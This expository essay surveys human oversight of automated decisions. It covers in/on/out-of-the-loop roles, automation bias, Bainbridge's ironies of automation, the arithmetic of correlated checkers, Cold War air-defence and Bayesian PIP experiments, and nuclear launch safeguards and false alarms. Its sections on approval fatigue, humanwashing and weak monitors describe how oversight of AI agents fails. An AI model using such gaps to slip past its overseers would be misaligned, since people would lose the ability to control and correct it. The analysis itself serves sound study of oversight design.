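# Human-machine decision systems and machine-monitored human teams

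## Two ways to combine people and machines in a decision

People and computers now share many decisions in which a mistake can kill, such as whether an object on a radar screen is hostile or whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. They do this in two main ways. In a *human-machine decision system*, a machine recommends or makes the decision, and a person supplies, approves or can stop part of it. For example, a navigation app picks a route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In a *machine-monitored human team*, two or more people decide together while a machine records, warns, blocks or advises them. For example, two pharmacists check a prescription together, and software warns them when two of the drugs interact dangerously.

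The same equipment can serve either arrangement, depending on what people let the software do. The US National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) describes two ways to guard a building. In the simple version, cameras record and display, and the guards make every decision. In the more ambitious version, software analyses the pictures, alerts the guards to unusual changes, and may sound an alarm or switch on lights by itself. Guards who find that the software mistakes dogs for people might trust it to detect movement but forbid it to do anything destructive.

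Human-machine decision systems have a large literature, under headings such as decision support and supervisory control, but machine-monitored teams have no settled name. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used "computer intervention in human decision making" for advice to an operator, protection against the operator's errors and similar help, and noted that the engineer William Rouse had called this "covert" interaction. *Socratic* (Seo, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses "task-time team coaching" for a program that follows a team at work, detects where the members' understanding of the task has diverged, and intervenes. The program improved the performance of pairs of people in two experiments, with few interventions. Aviation has its own vocabulary, which goes back to Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's 1980 proposal that machines monitor pilots. Evidence on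 whether such monitoring works is spread across several fields that seldom cite one another.

An older distinction concerns who is helping whom. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took from J. D. North the phrase "mechanically extended man" for systems in which the operator supplies the initiative and judgment while the machine extends the operator's arm or eye. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, saw that operators of large military control systems mostly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, so the people extended the machine. He wanted a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a diary of his own working hours, in which about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparatory work such as finding and converting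 figures and plotting graphs. One man's diary is weak evidence, but most designers still say they want the division of labour he proposed.

### Stages, loops and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, so the question "Who makes the decision?" is usually too coarse.

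Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's decisions. With a person *in the loop*, the machine acts only after that person approves. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts unless that person stops it. With people *out of the loop*, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied these categories to robotic weapons and warned that a person on the loop may have such limited oversight of a weapon that they are effectively out of the loop. The report counted such weapons as fully autonomous.

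A person can be in the loop at one stage of a decision and out of it at another. Suppose a bank's software collects the details of every card payment and scores each one as normal or suspicious. A clerk sees the suspicious payments and decides whether to block the card. The clerk is in the loop at the choosing stage, because the bank blocks no card until the clerk approves. But the clerk is out of the loop at the interpreting stage, so a fraudulent payment that the software scores as normal goes through before anyone can object. The bank can truthfully claim that a human makes every blocking decision, even though no human checks the payments scored as normal. The National Research Council saw the same danger in military systems, where a machine that never fires a weapon can still bias the information a person uses when deciding to fire.

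The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. The scale ranks ten ways for an operator and a computer to divide a job.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has already decided | In the loop |
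| 2–4 | Lists options, or picks one that the person may ignore | In the loop |
| 5 | Picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7–10 | Does the whole job; the levels differ in whether the person hears about it afterwards | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes a great deal because at level 6 a distracted supervisor has, in effect, consented. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, makes the same distinction in a shorter scale for aviation, between a mode in which the person must agree before the system acts and the next, in which the person can only veto. Giving a whole system a single level also hides differences between its stages. The bank's fraud check is at level 5 for blocking cards and at level 7 or above for scoring payments.

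Practice is moving toward less direct human control. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a person in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move that person onto the loop as confidence in the systems grew. This shift may be hard to avoid with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats approving each of an agent's actions as impossible, and describes a further position, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review results in bulk. These reviewers learn late about harm to any one individual.

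Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the image of the loop, which comes from control engineering. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the motors change what the sensors pick up next. A person who joins that circuit is in a loop. Most decision systems, they argue, have no such circuit, because information arrives from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to those places. The phrase "in the loop" also blurs two meanings. A colleague who says "keep me in the loop" wants information and usually expects to do nothing about it, whereas a person in a control loop has to act. They use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe while leaving out what that human can see or change.

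The objection is sound for a loan or a welfare claim, but weaker for an air-defence battery, because its radar follows the target before and after the shot. Even where no circuit exists, the three phrases are still useful for describing what happens when the person does nothing. They don't answer the other questions Wilson and colleagues would ask: who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect.

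*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the person different jobs, which partly explains the confusion about it. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorise grave actions, and in machine learning their responses help train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" all day may be doing the training job quite well but hardly doing the other two.

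### Why keep people, and why not

The usual first argument for keeping people in a decision is that they know things the machine does not. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter of the same National Research Council study, adds that automated systems tend to be brittle: under overload they fail suddenly and often without warning, while human performance declines gradually and stays partly useful. Some of the chapter's evidence is out of date. It cites the voice assistant Siri and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which interpreted each utterance in isolation, and current language models do not do this. The argument that people know more now rests mainly on information that never reached the machine, such as a telephone call or something an officer saw an hour ago.

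People also matter in cases that designers did not foresee. Licklider expected operators to handle very improbable situations, and pointed out that the combined probability of these situations is often too high to neglect. A person with other sources of information may also notice that the machine is wrong in an ordinary case. Responsibility is another reason to involve people. Human Rights Watch considered holding the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot responsible for an unlawful attack by a fully autonomous weapon, and found every option unsatisfactory.

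But people are slow. Licklider thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical military decision, and some failures allow far less time. In a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, an example Bainbridge gave, a fault can develop within seconds. Only a reliable automatic response is fast enough, and she advised against building the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People may also judge two similar cases differently. For complex decisions with high stakes, the National Research Council prefers a formal procedure with explicit probabilities and values for each outcome, partly because it leads to more consistent action than intuition does.

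People who are supposed to check a machine often don't. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow the machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Errors of commission are much easier to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias. The rates were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Errors are probably at least this common in ordinary work. The design could not detect omissions, because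 participants always saw advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. Participants also decided before they saw the advice, which reduces over-reliance according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Explanations from the machine are a less dependable remedy. They can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An interface that requires one click to accept a suggestion but a form to reject it will therefore record many acceptances that don't reflect the user's judgement.

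### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching it, and automation makes them worse at taking over.

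She based her account of monitoring on vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed.

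Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

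In the last step of her argument, she concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer is there because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable, and has no clear standard for doing so if human judgment was too poor for the task in the first place.

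Bainbridge wanted to keep people in these systems. She recommended simulator practice, alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, and a short period of hands-on control in each shift. She also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. She objected to the job of a monitor who does nothing until the outcome depends on them. Her argument implies that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most expensive training. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds that society may still hold the passive monitor responsible for the result.

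Supervisors of AI agents often face so many requests for permission that they stop reading them closely, a problem Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues also believe that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, and they describe part of the evidence on AI as initial, including a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The older finding that unused skills decay is better supported.

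### When a second checker helps

A person can review a machine's output, or a machine can monitor people. In both arrangements the second checks the first, and how much safety this adds depends on how often each misses an error and whether they miss the same ones.

Suppose that each misses a share *p* of the errors that come before them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability *p* × *p*. Usually they are not independent, because some cases are hard for everybody. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the two checkers always miss together. The chance that both miss is then

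P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two checkers' misses. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one checker's misses, multiplied by *r*, the share of that variance the two checkers have in common.

If each checker misses 10% of errors, one checker alone lets 100 out of 1,000 through. Adding a second with *r* = 0 cuts that to 10, or 1% of all errors. With *r* = 0.5, the second checker, whether a person or a program, misses 55 of the 100 errors the first one missed, so it catches a little under half of them instead of nine-tenths, and 5.5% of all errors get through. At *r* = 1, the second checker catches none of the errors the first one missed.

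A less accurate second checker can be more useful than a better one whose mistakes overlap more with the first checker's. If the second checker misses 20% of errors, independently of the first, the two together miss 2%, compared with 5.5% for a better second checker whose misses correlate with the first's at *r* = 0.5.

Automation bias raises *r*. Someone who looks only where the machine has pointed will miss nearly everything the machine misses, even if they are good at spotting problems on their own. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines such omissions. A model with a narrow task leaves out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and a clinician who trusts the model is then unlikely to find it independently. Two checkers who rely on the same sensor or the same faulty database also have a high *r*. Using separate sources of information lowers *r*, and so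 does having the person decide before seeing the machine's answer.

The formula covers only misses, but a second checker also adds false alarms if a flag from either one is enough to raise the alarm. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, the pair wrongly flags 9.75%. Requiring both to flag a case cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but an error then gets through if either checker misses it. With the checkers above, which each miss 10% of errors, and *r* = 0, the pair misses 19% of errors, compared with 10% for one checker alone.

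## Air-defence experiments of the 1950s and 1960s

In the early Cold War, two groups of American researchers studied how people should deal with warnings of an air attack, but they used machines in opposite ways. At the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, psychologists left every decision to a crew. Machines produced simulated raids, and the staff told the crew how it had done. These crews were an early and rather weak form of machine-monitored team. At the University of Michigan, the psychologist Ward Edwards designed a human-machine decision system in which people judged reports one at a time and a computer worked out what the reports meant together.

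### RAND's simulated raids

In an air-defence direction centre, a crew followed aircraft on radar, compared them with flight plans and sent fighters to intercept any they could not account for. RAND set up its Systems Research Laboratory in 1951 to study such crews at work. Chapman (1957) explained in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* that the experiments were based on the idea that a crew would find better ways of working on its own if it wanted the whole system to succeed and could see how far its results fell short. The researchers therefore left the men free to change their procedures, gave them harder and harder raids, and reported the results to them.

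The laboratory was a copy of the direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, with partial copies of three early-warning stations. *Some Documents of Historical Interest*, a collection from the System Development Corporation (SDC), which RAND created to take over the work, includes a 1956 internal history that describes the laboratory. IBM machines computed what the radar screens would show. The staff could prepare this in advance because the crew's actions hardly affected the incoming traffic. They played out the air combat by hand. People also did much of the monitoring. When the method moved to real radar sites, a team of observers followed each exercise with maps, lists and scripts.

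Chapman described four experiments of about forty men and six weeks each, but the internal history shows that they varied more. In the first, Casey, 28 college students manned the station from February to June 1952. In Cowboy, early in 1953, a military crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks. Cobra lasted five weeks in February and March 1954 and helped train new laboratory staff. Cogwheel lasted two weeks that June and was mainly a course for Air Force officers.

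By the end the crews could handle several times the load they had started with. According to Chapman, they had learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. For example, a crew might stop following an airliner closely once it had matched a flight plan. Chapman, John Kennedy, Allen Newell and William Biel concluded in *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959) that complex systems perform as their designers want only if designers and managers leave operators room to adapt.

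It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because Chapman credited both realistic practice and knowledge of results, and described no crew that practised without being told its results. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study that uses archival documents, also describes the psychologists as part of the system they were studying, since they had to intervene constantly to keep the simulation going. They learned how to simulate air defence but developed little theory of how best to organise people and machines.

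Learning what to ignore was also risky, because the crews learned it from raids that the staff had designed, and a real attack might have looked like the traffic they had learned to skip. Feedback on past raids could correct this only after somebody had noticed the mistake. Nothing in the design warned a crew during an error. Researchers later wanted AI advisers to give human rescue teams this kind of warning.

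The Air Force liked the results enough to put the method into service. In 1953 a joint group from RAND and the Air Defense Command recommended running simulated raids at operational sites and giving the whole team immediate feedback. The equipment failed its first field test in August 1954 and passed a second a year later. By May 1956 seven air divisions had the programme, and each received two new problems a month.

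RAND also took on training for SAGE, a network in which computers would do much of the tracking and identification of aircraft. According to the internal history, SAGE would need more people than the manual system, with greater skill and closer teamwork. Bainbridge argued 27 years later that automation can make training more important.

### Judging reports one at a time

Edwards thought that feedback and practice would leave a basic weakness in place. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) complained that command systems collected and displayed information in sophisticated ways but still interpreted it as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide. He split interpretation into judging how strongly each report points towards an attack, which takes an expert, and combining the judgements, which is arithmetic. In a Probabilistic Information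 Processing system, or PIP, people make the judgements and a computer combines them.

The expert expresses each judgement as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report would be if one hypothesis were true than if another were. Suppose a country is three times as likely to recall its diplomats when it is about to attack as when it is not. A report of a recall then has a ratio of 3 in favour of attack. A ratio of 1 means that the report makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts against an attack. The computer multiplies:

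posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The prior odds are the odds before the reports came in, the posterior odds are the odds afterwards, and each L is the ratio for one report. The rule comes from Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a report D as P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), where P(D|H) is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true. Dividing the equation for one hypothesis by the equation for another cancels P(D) and leaves the rule for odds.

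Suppose an attack and no attack seem equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and three reports arrive with ratios of 3, 3 and 11. The posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 3 × 11 = 99 to 1, or a probability of 99%, although no single report is conclusive. If the prior odds had been 5 to 1 against an attack, the same reports would have given only 19.8 to 1 in favour.

Edwards's team first planned to ask for P(D|H) itself, but found that they could not. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) gives the example of a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers on it. If the report specifies candied edelweiss, it becomes less probable under every hypothesis, though the kind of flower has nothing to do with war. Such irrelevant detail cancels out in a ratio of two of these probabilities.

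A commander would watch the computed odds and could overrule them if they were absurd, which Edwards hoped would seldom happen. The commander would keep final authority but would no longer have to work out the odds from the reports. The computer could also recommend an action if somebody supplied a value for each possible outcome.

### Why people alone were too cautious

The case for PIP rested on experiments in which people drew weaker conclusions than the evidence justified, which Edwards called *conservatism*. In the simplest version, students knew that some bags held mostly blue poker chips and others mostly red, in proportions such as 60 to 40. The experimenters picked a bag at random, drew chips one at a time, replacing each one, and asked how likely the bag was to be mostly blue. With a 60 to 40 split, each blue chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each red chip divides them by 1.5.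 When one colour was ahead by 25 chips, the correct probability that the bag held mostly that colour was above 0.9999, but students typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90.

People might be cautious because they underrate each piece of evidence, combine the pieces badly, or dislike giving extreme answers. All three probably contribute, but combining the evidence badly seems to matter most. Edwards described a study in which nurses judged the likelihood ratios of patients' signs and symptoms, then gave overall probabilities for the same patients. Multiplying a nurse's own ratios gave considerably higher odds than the nurse's overall judgement. Reluctance to give extreme answers explains less, since students who answered in odds, which have no upper limit, were less cautious than those who gave probabilities but still too cautious.

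Multiplying odds is also unintuitive. A report that doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 should also double them from 100:1 to 200:1. In probabilities, the first change is from 50% to about 67%, while the second is from 99.0% to 99.5%, which hardly looks like a change. Edwards had to teach this to the students who gave running odds in his main experiment.

Conservatism had an exception. When the evidence was nearly worthless, people moved too far, and gave probabilities more extreme than Bayes's theorem justified.

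### PIP against its rivals

*A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)* (Kaplan and Newman, 1963) reports an early test of PIP at the System Development Corporation. Eighteen students each saw 40 maps, one after another, with the position of a bomb burst on each, and had to work out whether an enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. Under PIP, the students judged how probable each burst was under each of these three strategies, and a computer used their judgments to calculate the probability of each strategy. Under the other method, the same students estimated the probability of each strategy directly. Both methods gave the highest probability to the correct strategy, but PIP reached higher probabilities, and did so faster in all but one condition. Less accurate bombing made the direct estimates worse but did not seem to affect PIP.

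This was a pilot study with serious flaws, most of which Kaplan and Newman pointed out themselves. The evidence was so strong that an ideal calculation usually gave a near-certain answer by the second map. The computer also rescaled the students' direct estimates to add up to 1, which lowered them and made the students look more cautious than they were. Some students said they were "quite sure" and then wrote down 0.6 or 0.7. In a follow-up the same year, which used a more complicated bombing problem, PIP did slightly worse than the direct estimates.

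Edwards's main experiment was far larger. He wanted expert judges but needed to control what they knew, so his team invented a world set in 1975, with a 50-page history, and spent about ten hours teaching it to students. The team chose the 36 students who did best on a hard examination, and 34 of them finished the experiment. Each worked alone, playing a duty officer in the Pentagon who read reports from radar, spies and satellites. There were 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, and after every report the student compared the likelihood of each of five possible wars with that of continued peace. Each comparison started at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

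The team built three alternatives to PIP and tried to make each as good as possible. In all three, the student had to combine the reports mentally.

| System | What the student gave after each report | Who combined the reports | Odds of war when PIP gave 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | How much more likely the report was before that war than in peace | Computer | 99 to 1 |
| PUP | The probability of war, on all the reports so far | Student | 4.6 to 1 |
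| POP | The odds, on all the reports so far | Student | 4.0 to 1 |
| PEP | A fair price for insurance against war, on all the reports so far | Student | 1.9 to 1 |

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) gives the comparison as odds of 99 to 1 from PIP against 4.5 to 1 from the next best system, or probabilities of 99% and about 82%. The team designed PEP to imitate the way commanders already worked, and it came last. The four systems gave closely matching results on which wars the evidence favoured, but differed in how much their odds changed in response to it. When PIP's odds changed tenfold, POP's changed by a factor of about 2.6.

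The whole advantage came from a small number of reports. Each student made 5,400 judgements, and in about nine out of ten of these, PIP students thought the report made practically no difference. On average, they gave a ratio of 2 to 1 or stronger about 105 times, while POP students changed their odds by that much only 16 times.

The famous figure of 99 to 1 needs some care because Edwards calculated it from straight lines fitted to the final odds, and his plots of those odds run only to about 10 to 1 in favour of war. The comparison at 99 to 1 therefore appears to extrapolate beyond the scenarios the students saw. He also admitted that the evidence in the scenarios had turned out much weaker than intended, and that the experiment showed little about how the systems would compare when reports were highly informative. There is solid evidence that PIP responded more strongly than the other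 systems, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

A second experiment with 11 of the students tested whether PIP's judges should see the computer's running total. Those who saw it responded less strongly to the evidence, apparently because they adjusted their ratios until the total looked right to them, which was closer to POP. Edwards concluded that designers should hide the total from the judges, though he expected this to be hard to enforce in a real command post.

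With experience, people's probability estimates can come much closer to a computer's. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, compared people with a computer using a modified version of Bayes's theorem over 30 sessions of simulated threat assessment at Ohio State University. Overall, people gave the correct hypothesis about as high a probability as the computer did, but the computer ranked it first more often. In a second experiment, with reports of varying reliability, people were often more confident than the evidence justified. Designers therefore cannot assume that people will be conservative in every setting, and the better argument for the computer may be that it picked the correct hypothesis more often.

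### Dependent reports, missing hypotheses and unproven odds

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each report adds something new. Suppose the second report in the earlier example, with its ratio of 3, is another agency's copy of the first. Its ratio should then be 1, and the odds should be 33 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. This is the same problem as correlated errors among checkers.

Edwards considered correlation between reports harmless when it arose only from the hypotheses being judged. If a country cancels its soldiers' leave and recalls its diplomats, both actions may follow from a plan to attack, and the computer can multiply the two reports' ratios. It can't simply do so when something other than the hypotheses links the reports. In a murder case, for example, the suspect's left-handedness and a blow from the left each mean little alone but much more together. An expert then has to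 judge each new report in the light of earlier ones, which brings back some of the mental work that PIP was meant to remove. The main experiment avoided the problem by using reports that had little to do with one another. Edwards accepted that this may have favoured PIP, and wanted to repeat the test with stories that unfold over time.

The hypotheses also have to be clear and cover every possibility. PIP can only compare the explanations that people give it. If the true explanation is missing, the computer may give very high odds to whichever wrong one fits least badly. Edwards's team included "some other major conflict" as a catch-all, but it was difficult to judge. The likelihood of a report of riots in Europe, for example, would depend on which other conflict it was and how probable that conflict was to begin with. The team found that this took a lot of explaining.

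It is also unclear whether PIP's larger odds were more accurate. Odds of 99 to 1 are well *calibrated* if the hypothesis turns out true in 99 of every 100 cases that receive them. Nobody could check this in the main experiment, because the wars were fictional and there was no way to calculate how strong the evidence in the reports really was. Edwards refused to treat the scenario writers' intentions as the truth, since the link between a report and a war might exist only in the writers' minds. He compared how far the same reports moved each system's odds and called the difference efficiency. But a program that squared every one of PIP's likelihood ratios would have scored as twice as efficient by that measure, without using any more information about the world.

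The best evidence on this point comes from a smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips, which Edwards included in his 1966 report. Phillips used pairs of letters as evidence, so he could calculate the correct odds. PIP's odds were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but they were roughly comparable with the correct ones and much closer to them than people's own running odds. This result supports using PIP where the judges understand how the evidence arises. It is weaker support for using PIP to assess a surprise attack, because nobody has a record of past cases to learn from.

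PIP can draw strong conclusions from many weak reports because it multiplies their likelihood ratios, but this also compounds small biases. Suppose a nervous judge gives a ratio of 1.2 in favour of attack to each of 20 meaningless reports. Starting from even odds, the computer multiplies these ratios and gets odds of about 38 to 1 in favour of attack. A person who combined the reports cautiously would make a smaller mistake. Conservatism wastes some good evidence but also limits the effect of bad evidence, so a system that removes it depends more heavily on the quality of each judgement.

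PIP was also slow. A scenario of 60 reports usually took 80 to 90 minutes, partly because the experimenters required at least a minute for each report. That pace may suit a crisis that builds up over days, but the crews who shot down aircraft by mistake in 1988 and 2003 had a few minutes at most.

### Formulas and experts

Edwards's division of labour fits a broader finding about expert judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one study. Later reviews of many more comparisons found much the same.

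Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in 1979 that a formula often predicted outcomes better than experts did even if it gave every cue the same weight. Somebody still had to choose the cues and decide whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and much worse at combining the information.

PIP has the same structure as these formulas, because taking logarithms turns its multiplication into a sum of one number per report. The weights in Meehl's formulas usually came from past cases with known outcomes, and researchers then checked the formulas' predictions against what happened. In PIP, an expert supplies a new weight for every report, often about an event that has never happened. Meehl's and Dawes's evidence is therefore a good reason to let a machine combine the weights, but it can't show that odds of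 99 to 1 on a war are accurate.

Meehl also recognised that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an expert learns that he has just broken his leg, the expert should ignore the prediction because the formula does not take the injury into account. The commander's veto in PIP is meant for such cases. But experts tend to find exceptions too often, and a commander who overrules the computer whenever its odds feel too high will bring back the caution that Edwards was trying to remove.

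## Nuclear launch control and its false alarms

Edwards wanted a computer to help a commander judge whether war was coming. The crews who would launch America's land-based nuclear missiles have the much narrower job of deciding whether an order is genuine. If it is, two officers carry it out together, and the equipment blocks them unless they have the right code and act at the same moment. This is about as strict as machine monitoring of a human team gets, and the equipment gives no advice. In warning systems, people instead check the machines, deciding whether to believe alarms raised by satellites, radars and computers.

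### How a crew launches a missile

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos on the northern plains. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, miles apart, with two officers on duty in each. According to public accounts by former launch officers and others, a launch would go roughly like this:

1. The president reads a code from a card to a senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre. This proves who is speaking and nothing else.
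2. The command centre sends the crews a short coded message with the war plan, the launch time and an unlock code.
3. In each launch centre, both officers decode the message and compare it with sealed codes from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
4. The officers enter the unlock code, without which the missiles will not respond.
5. They turn their keys together. One person cannot work all the switches.
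6. The key turn counts as one vote. The missiles leave when a second launch centre votes too.

Steps 3 and 5 apply the *two-person rule*, which requires at least two authorised people to be present wherever anyone could access a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who didn't understand the procedure would not count.

The lock in step 4 is a type of *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming or launching a weapon. These locks arose from concern about allies' access to American weapons. In December 1960, a group from Congress's atomic energy committee toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and found American bombs on allied fighters guarded by a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

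| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the order | A forged or garbled order | A genuine order based on false information |
| Two officers with separate keys | One officer acting alone, or one officer's misreading | Two officers who agree to break the rules, or who misread the message in the same way |
| Coded lock | A crew or a thief without the code | Anyone who has the code |
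| Second launch centre | One rogue crew that has the code | Two rogue crews |

A lock also needs a secret code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear procedures, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared delay more than misuse. The Air Force denies that it ever used such a code. The motive is plausible whether or not the code was used, since any safeguard that can stop a wrongful launch can also stop a lawful one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because commanders want weapons that always work on a proper order and never work otherwise.

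Minuteman's designers eased the dilemma with spare crews. If each officer has a 5% chance of failing to act on a genuine order, independently of the others, a crew fails 9.75% of the time because both its officers must act. The squadron needs votes from only two of its five crews, so it fails only about 0.04% of the time. Suppose also that one officer in 1,000 would launch without an order if given the code. The probability that both officers in a particular crew would do so is one in a million, and the probability that at least two of the five crews would do so is about one in 100 billion.

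These inputs are invented, and the last result is far too optimistic because it assumes that officers fail independently. They train together and pick up each other's habits. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their proficiency tests or known about the cheating. This was far less serious than an unauthorised launch, but the tests were supposed to establish that each officer could check the other.

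The vote also has an exception, because an enemy might destroy four of a squadron's five centres. In Blair's account, a single vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels. A second crew is normally in the loop, since a launch needs its vote. Once the timer is running, that crew is only on the loop, and it can cancel the launch only if its communications still work.

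### One person at the top

The US president will probably talk to advisers before ordering a nuclear launch, but does not need the agreement of the defense secretary or Congress. Officers at the Pentagon check the president's identity but not the reasons for the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017. But an underground launch crew has almost no information for judging whether an order is legal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

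The case for leaving the decision to one person is that it is faster. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. After detection and a conference call, the president might have only a few minutes left to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

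This argument applies to retaliation while enemy missiles are in the air, but not to a first strike, for which the president picks the moment and could wait for a second signature. In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Congress has not adopted any such requirement. The president alone can still decide to use nuclear weapons, while turning the launch keys, which requires hardly any judgment, takes two people.

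### Three false alarms

The president's decision would depend heavily on what the warning system reported. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon and its backup command post. Launch crews received a preliminary warning, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, but the president was not aboard.

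NORAD's officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded that the screens were wrong. This took about six minutes. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computer, whereas RAND's crews in the 1950s knew that their raids were simulated.

Four command posts showed the attack, but they all got their data from the same source, so the second, third and fourth screens added no evidence to the first. This corresponds to *r* = 1 in the formula for two checkers.

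In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. The displays cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's displays showed something else, and NORAD's showed no attack. Bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers doubted the alarm because the numbers followed no sensible pattern, the command posts' displays disagreed and, again, the sensors had detected nothing.

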